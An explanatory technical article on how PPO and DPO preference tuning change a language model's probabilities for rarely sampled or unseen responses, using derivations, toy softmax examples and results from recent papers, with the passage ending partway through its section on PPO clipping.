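# How PPO and DPO change a language model on responses it rarely sampled

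## The two training methods and what counts as a rarely sampled response

Preference tuning is a stage of language-model training in which a person or another AI model compares two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Training then shifts the model towards responses like the preferred ones. This stage usually follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text, and a round of training in which it learns to imitate example answers. Developers like using comparisons because people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't easily write a good one.

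Much of the research on preference tuning compares two algorithms. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a general reinforcement-learning algorithm. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) tested it on simulated robots and Atari games, and OpenAI later applied it to language models. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses a simple classification loss on preference comparisons, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed can replace reinforcement learning. DPO is still in use. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert names Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, among those trained with it, though he thinks most large laboratories have the resources for methods with higher peak performance.

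PPO trains on responses the model has just written, while standard DPO trains on pairs of responses collected beforehand. The two methods can therefore have different effects on a response that the model rarely writes or that is missing from the collected pairs. Most of the mathematics needed to describe this difference is common to both methods.

### A language model as a policy

A language model writes a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$, the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

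$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\cdot \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and each factor is the probability of one token given the prompt and the tokens before it. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each state. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the prompt and the tokens so far as the state, and the next token as the action. So "policy" below means the language model, regarded as a probability distribution over responses.

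A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so nearly every long response is rare as an exact string, including the ones a model typically writes. For example, a response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 0.00003. An unusual response is much less probable than its alternatives, often because of a few tokens. Lowering one of those hundred probabilities from 0.9 to 0.001 makes the whole response 900 times less probable. It can also make more sense to measure the total probability of a kind of response, such as all answers in verse.

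Before preference tuning, developers usually run supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of example answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, describes a typical case with about 13,000 training prompts. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model then serves as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the policy should stay close to it.

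### From preference pairs to a reward

For example, a model could give any of these three responses to the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" Response A explains that air scatters blue light more than red. Response B says only that the color has to do with sunlight and air. Response C gives the same explanation as A and also explains why sunsets are red.

The Bradley-Terry model turns comparisons among such responses into numbers. It assumes that each response has a reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

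$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}, \qquad \text{where}\quad d = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

If A, B and C have rewards of 1, 0 and 3, people prefer A to B about 73% of the time and C to A about 88% of the time. Rewards of 101 and 100 for A and B would give the same 73%, so comparisons can show the differences between rewards for the same prompt but not their absolute level.

Under this model, two responses that split the labellers must have similar rewards, so disagreement is informative. It is also common, since the labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. But assuming a single score per response is a strong assumption, because such scores cannot represent a population that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

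For PPO, developers first fit an explicit reward model, a separate network $r_\phi$ that outputs a score for any prompt and response. With $y_w$ for the preferred response in a pair, $y_l$ for the other and $\mathcal{D}$ for the dataset of pairs, the network's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The loss falls as the network scores preferred responses higher relative to rejected ones. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and OpenAI trained on every pair within a ranking. Most of those responses came from supervised models, and some came from models already trained with PPO. Because adding a constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged, OpenAI shifted the scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

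### The shared objective and its optimum

Both PPO and DPO start from the same goal, which is to earn a high reward without moving far from the reference model. For a single prompt $x$, the quantity to maximise is as follows (training averages it over prompts):

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are the same. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of PPO to language models, gives several reasons for the penalty, including that it keeps the policy near responses for which the learned reward is valid. Without the penalty, the best policy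 for a given reward would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or divide it among responses tied for the highest score.

If the policy can be any distribution at all, the objective has an exact solution. Divide by $-\beta$, so that maximising becomes minimising:

$$-\frac{J(\pi)}{\beta} = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{w(x,y)}, \qquad w(x,y) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

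This is almost a KL divergence, except that the weights $w$ do not in general sum to 1 over all responses. Dividing them by their own sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y w(x,y)$, repairs that and leaves a constant behind:

$$-\frac{J(\pi)}{\beta} = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x), \qquad \pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{w(x,y)}{Z(x)} = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, the minimum is where the divergence is zero, at $\pi = \pi^*$. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) treats this result as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence, and the optimum as the posterior.

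Suppose the reference model gives A a probability of 60%, B 39% and C 1%. With $\beta = 1$, the optimum gives A 73%, B 18% and C 9%. With $\beta = 0.5$, it gives A 50%, B 4% and C 46%. The optimum multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}/Z(x)$, which depends on the response's reward and not on how rare the response was. It can therefore make C nearly as common as A, even if C's reward of 3 is a mistake.

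### How PPO approaches the optimum

PPO moves the policy towards $\pi^*$ in rounds. In each round, the current policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. The reference model computes probabilities for the same text, which are used to calculate the KL penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that implementations usually add the reward at the end of the response and spread the penalty over the tokens, subtracting roughly $\beta\log(p/q)$ for each token, where $p$ is the token's probability under the policy and $q$ its probability under the reference model. Another network, the value model, predicts how much reward is still to come at each point. The difference between the outcome and this prediction gives the token's advantage, an estimate of how much better the token did than expected.

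Training then raises the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with negative advantage. PPO commonly takes one to four gradient steps on a batch before it samples a new one, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. These steps need no new human labels, because the reward model scores whatever the policy writes. OpenAI's PPO stage for InstructGPT, for example, used 31,000 unlabeled prompts.

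The loop contains two older versions of the policy. The old policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, generated the current batch, and PPO replaces it every round. The probability ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$ for a token therefore starts each round at 1, and PPO's clipping rule removes the incentive to push it beyond a set interval around 1. The KL penalty compares the policy with the reference model, which stays fixed for the whole run. The policy can end up far from the reference model after many rounds of small changes, even if each change is well inside the clipping interval.

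### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO uses the formula for the optimum in reverse. Instead of starting from a reward and searching for the best policy, it starts from a policy and works out the reward for which that policy would be best. Take the logarithm of the formula for $\pi^*$ and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = h_{\pi^*}(x,y) + \beta\log Z(x), \qquad \text{where}\quad h_\pi(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

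On its own this is of little practical use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response and nobody can compute it. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt:

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \big[h_{\pi^*}(x,y_w) + \beta\log Z(x)\big] - \big[h_{\pi^*}(x,y_l) + \beta\log Z(x)\big]$$

The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ depends on the prompt and not on the response, so it appears identically in both brackets and cancels. What remains contains only probabilities that two language models can compute directly. Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, insert the gap into the reward-model loss, and the result is the DPO loss:

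$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_w) - h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The quantity $h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y)$ is the implicit reward, which is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the reference model's. In the sky example, at the optimum for $\beta = 1$, the implicit reward of A is $\log(0.734/0.60) \approx 0.20$ and that of B is $\log(0.176/0.39) \approx -0.80$. Each is below the true reward (1 for A and 0 for B) by $\log Z(x) \approx 0.80$, so this term cancels when we subtract one implicit reward from the other, and the difference is still exactly 1.

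Rafailov and colleagues also proved that the substitution can represent any reward function, up to a constant added for each prompt, provided that the reference model gives every response a probability above zero.

*Direct Preference Optimization* describes a recipe in which the reference model generates both responses in every pair and people then label them. It notes that practitioners would rather reuse public datasets, as its own experiments did. The summarisation pairs came from a different, though similarly trained, model, and the dialogue pairs came from a large model of unknown identity. For dialogue, the experiments used a reference model fine-tuned on the preferred responses, to bring it closer to the model that had generated the pairs.

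Training is on-policy if the responses come from the current policy and off-policy if they come from elsewhere. It is online if new responses keep arriving during training and offline if the dataset is fixed. These distinctions are separate, as Zhao and colleagues point out. For example, a run that keeps requesting new responses from a stronger model is online but off-policy. PPO is online and close to on-policy, though its responses become slightly outdated while it reuses a batch. Standard DPO is offline. Even if the reference model wrote all the pairs, they match the policy only at the first step and become more outdated as the policy changes.

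### Two directions of KL divergence

KL divergence is not symmetric, and the order of its arguments determines which distribution it averages over. The reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi^*)$, averages over responses sampled from the policy, while the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_\theta)$, averages over responses sampled from the target. Estimating the reverse KL therefore requires samples from the current policy, or older samples that have been reweighted, but a fixed dataset drawn from the target is enough to estimate the forward KL.

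The two directions of KL divergence differ greatly for rare responses. Suppose the policy gives 10% probability to a response to which the reference model gives 0.01%. That response contributes $0.1 \times \log 1000 \approx 0.69$ to the reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$, but only about $-0.0007$ to the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)$. Reverse KL therefore heavily penalizes a policy for giving high probability to a response that the reference model rarely produces. If the policy instead gives low probability to a response that the reference model often produces, the forward KL has the large term.

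Lambert shows that supervised fine-tuning minimises a forward KL from the data to the policy, and the algebra in the previous sections shows that the KL-regularised objective is a reverse KL to $\pi^*$. The second result holds only if the objective includes the KL penalty. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that recent recipes for training AI agents, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, omit this penalty, so the formula for $\pi^*$ does not describe their target policy.

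DPO has features of both forward-KL and reverse-KL training. Its loss is, up to a constant, a forward KL between distributions over which of two responses wins, averaged over the pairs in the dataset rather than over responses the current policy would write. DPO aims for the optimum of a reverse-KL problem, but it trains on data that need not come from the policy.

### Three meanings of "out of distribution"

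Discussions of both methods often call a response "out of distribution", which can mean any of three things. The response may have low probability under the current policy, so PPO will seldom sample it. It may be absent from the preference data, so no label applies to it directly and any reward for it is an extrapolation. Or it may have zero probability under the reference model, so $\pi^*$ also gives it zero probability, whatever its reward.

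The table below gives a wider range of answers to the earlier question about the sky, this time with a policy partway through training. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Response | Current policy | In the preference data? | Reference model | Out of distribution in what sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain explanation of scattering | 0.50 | Yes | 0.40 | None |
| Explanation with a note on sunsets | 0.20 | No | 0.01 | Absent from the data |
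| Explanation in verse, written by another model | 0.0001 | Yes | 0.0001 | Improbable under the policy |
| Explanation in Welsh | 0.00001 | No | 0.00001 | Improbable under the policy and absent from the data |
| Explanation ending in a symbol that the reference model blocks | 0.02 | Yes | 0 | Impossible under the reference model |

PPO will often sample the note on sunsets, and each time the policy receives whatever score the reward model extrapolates. DPO's loss has no term for that response. DPO trains directly on the answer in verse, which PPO will hardly ever produce. Neither method has much direct evidence about the answer in Welsh. Whether a response is rare therefore depends on the distribution used to measure it. Here, a rare response is one with low but positive probability under the sampling distribution, which is the distribution that produced the training responses. For PPO, these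 come from a recent copy of the policy, and for DPO, they come from the source of the pairs. An unseen response is one that never occurs in the training data or samples, even if it is probable.

An ordinary language model gives every token a positive probability, so the exact zero in the last row arises only if someone blocks certain tokens in the reference model but not in the policy. The KL penalty would then be infinite and the DPO loss would divide by zero. A response whose probability is positive but too small for it to appear in any realistic number of samples is far more common. For PPO, such a small probability has much the same practical effect as zero, though $\pi^*$ may still give the response substantial probability if its reward is high enough.

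If preferences followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, comparisons were unlimited and linked every possible response, and training always found the best policy, PPO and DPO would both arrive at $\pi^*$, and a rare response would have the same final probability under either. Real training has a finite set of pairs, a limited number of samples and a network whose weights all responses share. PPO directly changes the probabilities of responses the policy samples, while DPO directly changes those of responses in the dataset. The probabilities of all other responses change only through the shared weights and the requirement that probabilities sum to 1. The question is where the two methods treat rare and unseen responses differently under these conditions, and how much of the difference comes from which policies score highest under their objectives and how much from which policies training reaches.

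## How far a single update moves a rare response

In a real language model, a response's probability depends on billions of weights that it shares with every other response, so it is hard to work out by hand what one training step does. It is easy in a toy model with a single prompt, a short list of possible responses and one adjustable number, the logit $s_y$, for each response $y$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

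$$\pi(y) = \frac{e^{s_y}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad \frac{\partial \pi(j)}{\partial s_y} = \pi(j)\big(\mathbf{1}[j=y] - \pi(y)\big)$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[j=y]$ equals 1 if $j$ and $y$ are the same response and 0 otherwise. Raising one response's logit lowers the probability of every other response in proportion to its current probability.

### Deriving the two updates

Leave the KL penalty aside for now, and let $\bar r = \sum_j \pi(j)\,r(j)$ be the policy's mean reward. A policy-gradient method changes each logit in proportion to the derivative of $\bar r$:

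$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial s_y} = \sum_j r(j)\,\pi(j)\big(\mathbf{1}[j=y]-\pi(y)\big) = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)$$

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) start from this formula in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* to study how quickly policy gradient training converges. The formula also describes the first gradient step in each round of PPO, when every probability ratio is still 1 and clipping has no effect.

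For DPO, let $m$ be the margin, meaning the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The softmax denominator is the same for both responses and cancels, so $m = \beta(s_w - s_l)$ plus a constant that depends only on the reference model. The loss for the pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$, and its derivative with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ therefore makes these changes:

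$$\Delta s_w = +\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m), \qquad \Delta s_l = -\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m), \qquad \Delta s_y = 0 \ \text{ for every other response}$$

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so the margin $m$ is 0 for every pair. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) notes that the weight $\sigma(-m)$ is then 1/2 and shrinks as $m$ grows.

The policy-gradient change is proportional to $\pi(y)$, the probability of the response. The DPO change depends on how far the pair's probabilities have moved relative to the reference model, so for the same movement, a response with a probability of one in a million gets the same push as one with a probability of one half.

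### A worked example

Suppose the policy gives four responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.0999 and 0.0001, and the last response gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0. The mean reward is 0.0001, so the expected policy gradient on the last response's logit is $0.0001 \times 0.9999$, or about 0.0001. If the same response is the chosen one in a DPO pair with $\beta = 0.1$ and $m = 0$, the gradient on its logit has magnitude $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$.

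The absolute sizes of the two pushes are not comparable, because developers choose the learning rate separately for each method and common optimisers rescale the gradients. The calculation therefore does not show that DPO moves the response 500 times as far. The more important difference is in how each push changes with the response's probability, so the table repeats the calculation for a single rewarded response at different starting probabilities.

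| Probability of the rewarded response | Expected policy-gradient push | DPO push as the chosen response | Chance of appearing in 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 9.5% |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 63% |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.05 | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.05 | practically 100% |

Under the policy gradient, the probability of a rare good response grows slowly at first, then faster as it rises. A response that is nearly as good can also delay this growth. Mei and colleagues give an example with three responses whose rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0.1. If the best response starts at 5% and the second best at 1%, training comes close to the best policy in about 100 steps. If those two probabilities are swapped, it takes more than 7,000. In the second case, the second-best response becomes the most likely first and raises the mean reward to nearly 0.9, which leaves the best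 response with a small advantage as well as a small probability. These steps use the exact gradient, so unlucky sampling does not cause the delay.

### How often the response appears in training

The DPO push of 0.05 applies only when the response is in a pair, so the average push over a whole dataset also depends on how often the response appears in it. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) derives this average. A response gains if the labellers prefer it to its competitors more often than the current policy's implicit rewards predict, and the gain is proportional to the response's frequency in the data.

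So what happens if the policy itself writes both responses in every pair? A pair made of $y$ and $j$ then turns up with probability $2\pi(y)\pi(j)$. At $m=0$ the response $y$ gets $+\beta/2$ when it wins and $-\beta/2$ when it loses, and the expected push is

$$2\beta\,\pi(y)\sum_{j}\pi(j)\Big[p(y\succ j)-\tfrac12\Big] \;\approx\; \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)$$

If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and reward gaps are small, so that $\sigma(d) \approx \tfrac12 + \tfrac{d}{4}$, the first DPO update on fresh pairs sampled from the policy is approximately the policy gradient, up to a constant. DPO therefore treats rare responses as a policy-gradient method does on that step. The factor $\pi(y)$, the policy's probability of the response, disappears when the pairs come from another source's dataset that contains the rare response more often than the policy would sample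 it.

The same outside data doesn't have this effect on a policy-gradient method that corrects for where the data came from. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) writes the gradient for responses drawn from another distribution $\mu$, weighting each sample by $\pi(y)/\mu(y)$. A response that $\mu$ produces 1,000 times as often as the policy gets a weight of 1/1,000 each time it is sampled, so its expected contribution to the gradient is still proportional to $\pi(y)$.

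### Expected pushes and single draws

The policy-gradient figures so far are averages over every response the policy might write. An actual run works from a finite batch. When the policy draws response $c$ and the response has advantage $A$, the changes to the logits are those given by Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*:

$$\Delta s_c = \eta A\,\big(1-\pi(c)\big), \qquad \Delta s_o = -\eta A\,\pi(o) \ \text{ for every other response } o$$

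The factor $\pi(c)$ is absent here because it came from the chance of drawing $c$. Once the policy has drawn a rare response, that response gets a nearly full-size push. Li also computes the length of the whole vector of logit changes. In the example with four responses, this vector is about 2.4 times as long when the policy draws the rarest response as when it draws the most common one with the same advantage.

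In a batch of 1,000 samples, the response with probability 0.0001 appears at least once with probability $1 - 0.9999^{1000}$, or about 9.5%. In the other 90.5% of batches, every reward is 0. If training measures advantage against the batch average, every advantage is also 0 and the update changes nothing. If the response appears once, its push is close to 1 for that sample and 0.001 after averaging over the batch. That is ten times the expected value of 0.0001, which also averages over the many batches where the response never appears.

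The same arithmetic applies to a response that mistakenly gets a high reward. The error does no direct harm until the policy samples the response. The update on that first sample raises the response's probability, which makes the policy more likely to sample it again.

The KL penalty depends on sampling too. With the penalty included, the derivation gives the same formula with $r(y)$ replaced by

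$$r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Suppose training has lowered a response's probability from 1% under the reference model to 0.01% under the policy. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty term adds $0.1\times\log 100 \approx 0.46$ to the response's reward, which favours raising its probability again. But the expected update is still multiplied by $\pi(y)$, now 0.0001, and in an actual run the bonus applies only when the policy samples the response. In Zhang's formula, too, the log-ratio enters the gradient only at sampled outcomes. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists three common estimates of the penalty, all of which use only the probabilities of tokens the policy sampled.

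*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) presents an estimator that computes the divergence over the whole vocabulary at each position of a sampled response. A rare next token therefore counts at that position even when the policy doesn't sample it, but the estimator doesn't evaluate the text that would have followed that token.

### Responses outside the pair

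DPO's update leaves the logit of every response outside the pair unchanged, but probabilities must still sum to 1. For a small step, the change in a log-probability is the response's own logit change minus the average logit change under the policy:

$$\Delta\log\pi(y) \approx \Delta s_y - \sum_j \pi(j)\,\Delta s_j$$

With $g = \eta\beta\sigma(-m)$, the average is $g\,(\pi_w-\pi_l)$, where $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the current probabilities of the chosen and the rejected response. This gives

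$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w) \approx g\,(1-\pi_w+\pi_l), \qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l) \approx -g\,(1+\pi_w-\pi_l), \qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_{\text{unseen}}) \approx -g\,(\pi_w-\pi_l)$$

The first expression is positive whenever some third response has any probability, so here the chosen response always becomes more likely. An unseen response becomes more likely only if the rejected response was more likely than the chosen one. In the example, choosing the response with probability 0.0001 over the one with probability 0.6 raises the log-probability of both remaining responses by $0.05\times0.5999\approx0.03$ at a learning rate of 1. Reversing the label lowers them by the same amount. The probabilities of all unseen responses change by the same percentage, whether the responses are good or bad, so DPO doesn't teach the toy model which of them to prefer.

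This appears to conflict with a theorem by Pan and colleagues, which states that a DPO step leaves a response's likelihood unchanged if the response lies outside the distribution that produced the pairs. Their proof treats each response's log-ratio to the reference model as a free quantity and doesn't require the probabilities to sum to 1. Strictly, the theorem holds for the logit in the toy model but not for the probability. The practical difference may be small if each entry on the list is a long exact string, because $\pi_w - \pi_l$ is then close to zero and the probabilities of unseen responses hardly change. Their practical point also still holds, since DPO has no term that specifically raises the probability of a good unseen response.

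A policy-gradient step also moves responses that it did not sample. If the policy draws $c$ with advantage $A$, Li's changes imply that a response $u$ outside the batch shifts by

$$\Delta\log\pi(u) \approx -\eta A\,\big(\pi(u)+\pi(c)-C\big), \qquad C=\sum_j\pi(j)^2$$

In the example, $C$ is about 0.46, so rewarding the response with probability 0.6 lowers the rarest response's probability, and rewarding the one with probability 0.3 raises it slightly.

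### Ma and colleagues' gradient-imbalance analysis

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that a mismatch between the two halves of DPO's gradient is the root cause of its weaknesses. They differentiate the loss with respect to the responses' probabilities instead of their logits, which gives

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial\pi_w}\Big/\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial\pi_l} = -\frac{\pi_l}{\pi_w}$$

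As training makes the chosen response more likely than the rejected one, the derivative for the chosen response becomes smaller than the derivative for the rejected one. Ma and colleagues conclude that DPO concentrates on the rejected responses and suggest this leads it to overestimate responses missing from the data.

Whether DPO's gradients are imbalanced depends on the variable they are taken with respect to. In *AdaDPO*, Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026) accept the concern and propose a correction, but they note that the gradients are balanced with respect to log-probabilities. In their example, the chosen response has probability 0.10 and the rejected one 0.02, and the derivative with respect to the chosen response's probability is one fifth as large as the other. In the toy model, however, the two logits move by equal and opposite amounts. The chosen response's probability then rises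 by about $0.092\,g$ and the rejected one's falls by about $0.022\,g$, so the response with the smaller derivative changes more in probability. The derivative measures how sensitive the loss is to a probability, which is different from how far that probability moves when training updates the network's logits.

Ma and colleagues' contrast with PPO has a similar weakness. They call PPO's reward-model loss balanced because its derivatives with respect to the two scores are equal and opposite, but so are the derivatives of DPO's loss with respect to its two implicit rewards.

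Their analysis of a training epoch doesn't depend on that comparison. For each response, they add up the DPO pushes on its logit from all its pairs to get a total $u(y)$. For a loss that is balanced in their sense, the total is roughly $u(y)\,\pi(y)$. They use this second total to represent PPO, and it differs from DPO's by the factor $\pi(y)$, as in the derivation above.

They then compare the two totals in a simulation with 100 responses, numbered 0 to 99. The policy's probabilities form a bell curve around one number, such as 45, and the labellers' preferences form another around a different number, such as 55. Pairs are drawn either uniformly or from the policy itself. With uniform pairs, DPO's largest pushes can fall far from both peaks, on responses that the policy rarely writes and the labellers don't especially like, while the totals that represent PPO stay more concentrated. With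 pairs from the policy, the two sets of totals look similar, as the expected DPO push for such pairs predicts. This suggests that the source of the pairs matters more than the shape of the loss. The simulation plots formulas for a single epoch and includes no PPO run.

Ma and colleagues partly withdraw their explanation for responses missing from the data. Comparing only the loss terms, they find that DPO may overestimate such responses less than a balanced loss does, and they suggest that PPO's advantage comes from its regularisation towards the reference model. In a small experiment with 20 prompts and 20 responses to each, they hid some of the prompt-response combinations from training. Plain DPO's average reward was 4.28 with nothing hidden, 3.98 with 20% hidden and 4.71 with 40% hidden, so it did not decline steadily as more combinations were hidden.

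Experiments with corrected losses give the theory limited support. Ma and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on a safety dataset, using a version of DPO that changes only the gradient. Strengthening only the gradient on chosen responses improved both helpfulness and harmlessness. Balancing the gradient in both directions, which is closer to the theory, did slightly worse than plain DPO, and Ma and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. Chen and colleagues compared their best runs with DPO's best. On AlpacaEval 2, where another model judges the answers, their method had a length-adjusted win rate of 48.3%, compared with 46.4% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, DPO led by 42.9% to 41.5%, which is within the margin of error.

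### What shared weights change

Ma and colleagues reach their formulas by assuming that the gradients of different responses' logits are equally long and nearly orthogonal, meaning that a change of weights which raises one logit leaves the others alone. That reduces a network to the toy model. Without the assumption, a small step moves the logit of any response $u$ by

$$\Delta s_u \approx \eta\sum_j K(u,j)\,p_j, \qquad K(u,j)=\nabla_\theta s_u\cdot\nabla_\theta s_j$$

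Here $p_j$ is the toy model's push on response $j$, without the learning rate, and $K$, the neural tangent kernel, measures how much training on one response carries over to another. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) presents a version of this formula for fine-tuning language models. In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, Tomihari (2026) derives a version for reinforcement learning that sums over everything the policy samples.

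Even modest overlap can outweigh the factor $\pi(y)$. If the responses at 0.3 and 0.0001 in the four-response example now both earn a reward of 1, the common one has an expected push of about 0.21 and the rare one about 0.00007. If $K$ is 1 for each response with itself, 0.1 between these two and 0 for all other pairs, the common response's push adds 0.021 to the rare one, which is 300 times the rare one's own push. So PPO can raise the probability of a response it has never sampled, good or bad, if that response resembles one it samples often and rewards.

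A DPO update moves a response $u$ outside the pair by $\eta\beta\sigma(-m)\,[K(u,y_w)-K(u,y_l)]$. The response rises if it has more in common with the chosen response than with the rejected one, regardless of its quality. The rule that the chosen response always rises does not carry over to real networks. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes chosen responses losing probability while the margin improves.

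Ma and colleagues defend orthogonality partly on the grounds that random directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost perpendicular. They also report a slightly negative average correlation, which they think would strengthen their conclusion. But the gradients of two answers to the same question are not random directions. Tomihari measured the internal feature vectors from which a model computes its next-token logits, and found an average cosine similarity between different samples of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, where 0 would mean orthogonal. Tomihari divides the kernel into two parts, and these vectors determine only one of them, so the figures don't refute the orthogonality assumption outright. Considering that part alone, raising a token's probability in one context tends to raise it in others.

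Real models also assign logits to tokens, not to whole responses. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) derives DPO's push on the token at a given position of a chosen response as $\beta\sigma(-m)(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. If the chosen and rejected responses begin with the same words, their pushes on those words cancel. A policy-gradient step pushes a sampled token by $A(1-p)$, which has the same $(1-p)$ factor. So once a response is in the batch, both methods push its improbable tokens harder than its predictable ones.

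Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, tested how rare tokens affect training in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learning logic puzzles. They used GRPO, a relative of PPO that replaces the value model with a comparison among several responses to the same prompt. Training only on sampled tokens with a probability below 0.25 changed the probabilities of common tokens more than training on the common tokens themselves did. In ordinary training, slightly fewer than half of the tokens with a positive advantage and a probability above 0.75 actually became more probable. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) also finds that rare tokens dominate the gradient while the policy remains close to the one that generated the batch. A rare token can therefore change the probabilities of many common ones when it is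 sampled.

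## What PPO's clipping does to rare tokens

After the first gradient step on a batch of responses, PPO's policy differs from the one that generated the batch, so the samples become a less reliable guide to what the updated policy would generate. PPO addresses this with clipping, which limits how much the objective can gain from a change in each sampled token's probability during one round. The limit is a percentage of the token's old probability, so a rare token's probability can rise by far less than a moderately common token's before reaching it.

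### The clipped objective

Let $\rho = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$ be the probability ratio of a sampled token and $A$ its advantage. PPO maximises

$$L^{\text{clip}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)\Big]$$

The clip function leaves $\rho$ unchanged between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, and returns the nearer endpoint outside that interval. A common choice is $\varepsilon = 0.2$, which gives an interval from 0.8 to 1.2. A token contributes a gradient of $\rho A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ when the minimum is $\rho A$, but no gradient when the minimum is an endpoint times $A$, because that term is constant.

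| Probability ratio | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Gradient raises the token | No gradient |
| Between 0.8 and 1.2 | Gradient raises the token | Gradient lowers the token |
| Above 1.2 | No gradient | Gradient lowers the token |

Clipping removes a token's gradient only when its ratio has already moved past the clipping limit in the direction its advantage favours. If a token has a positive advantage but updates from other tokens have pushed its ratio down to 0.5, the gradient still pushes the ratio back up.

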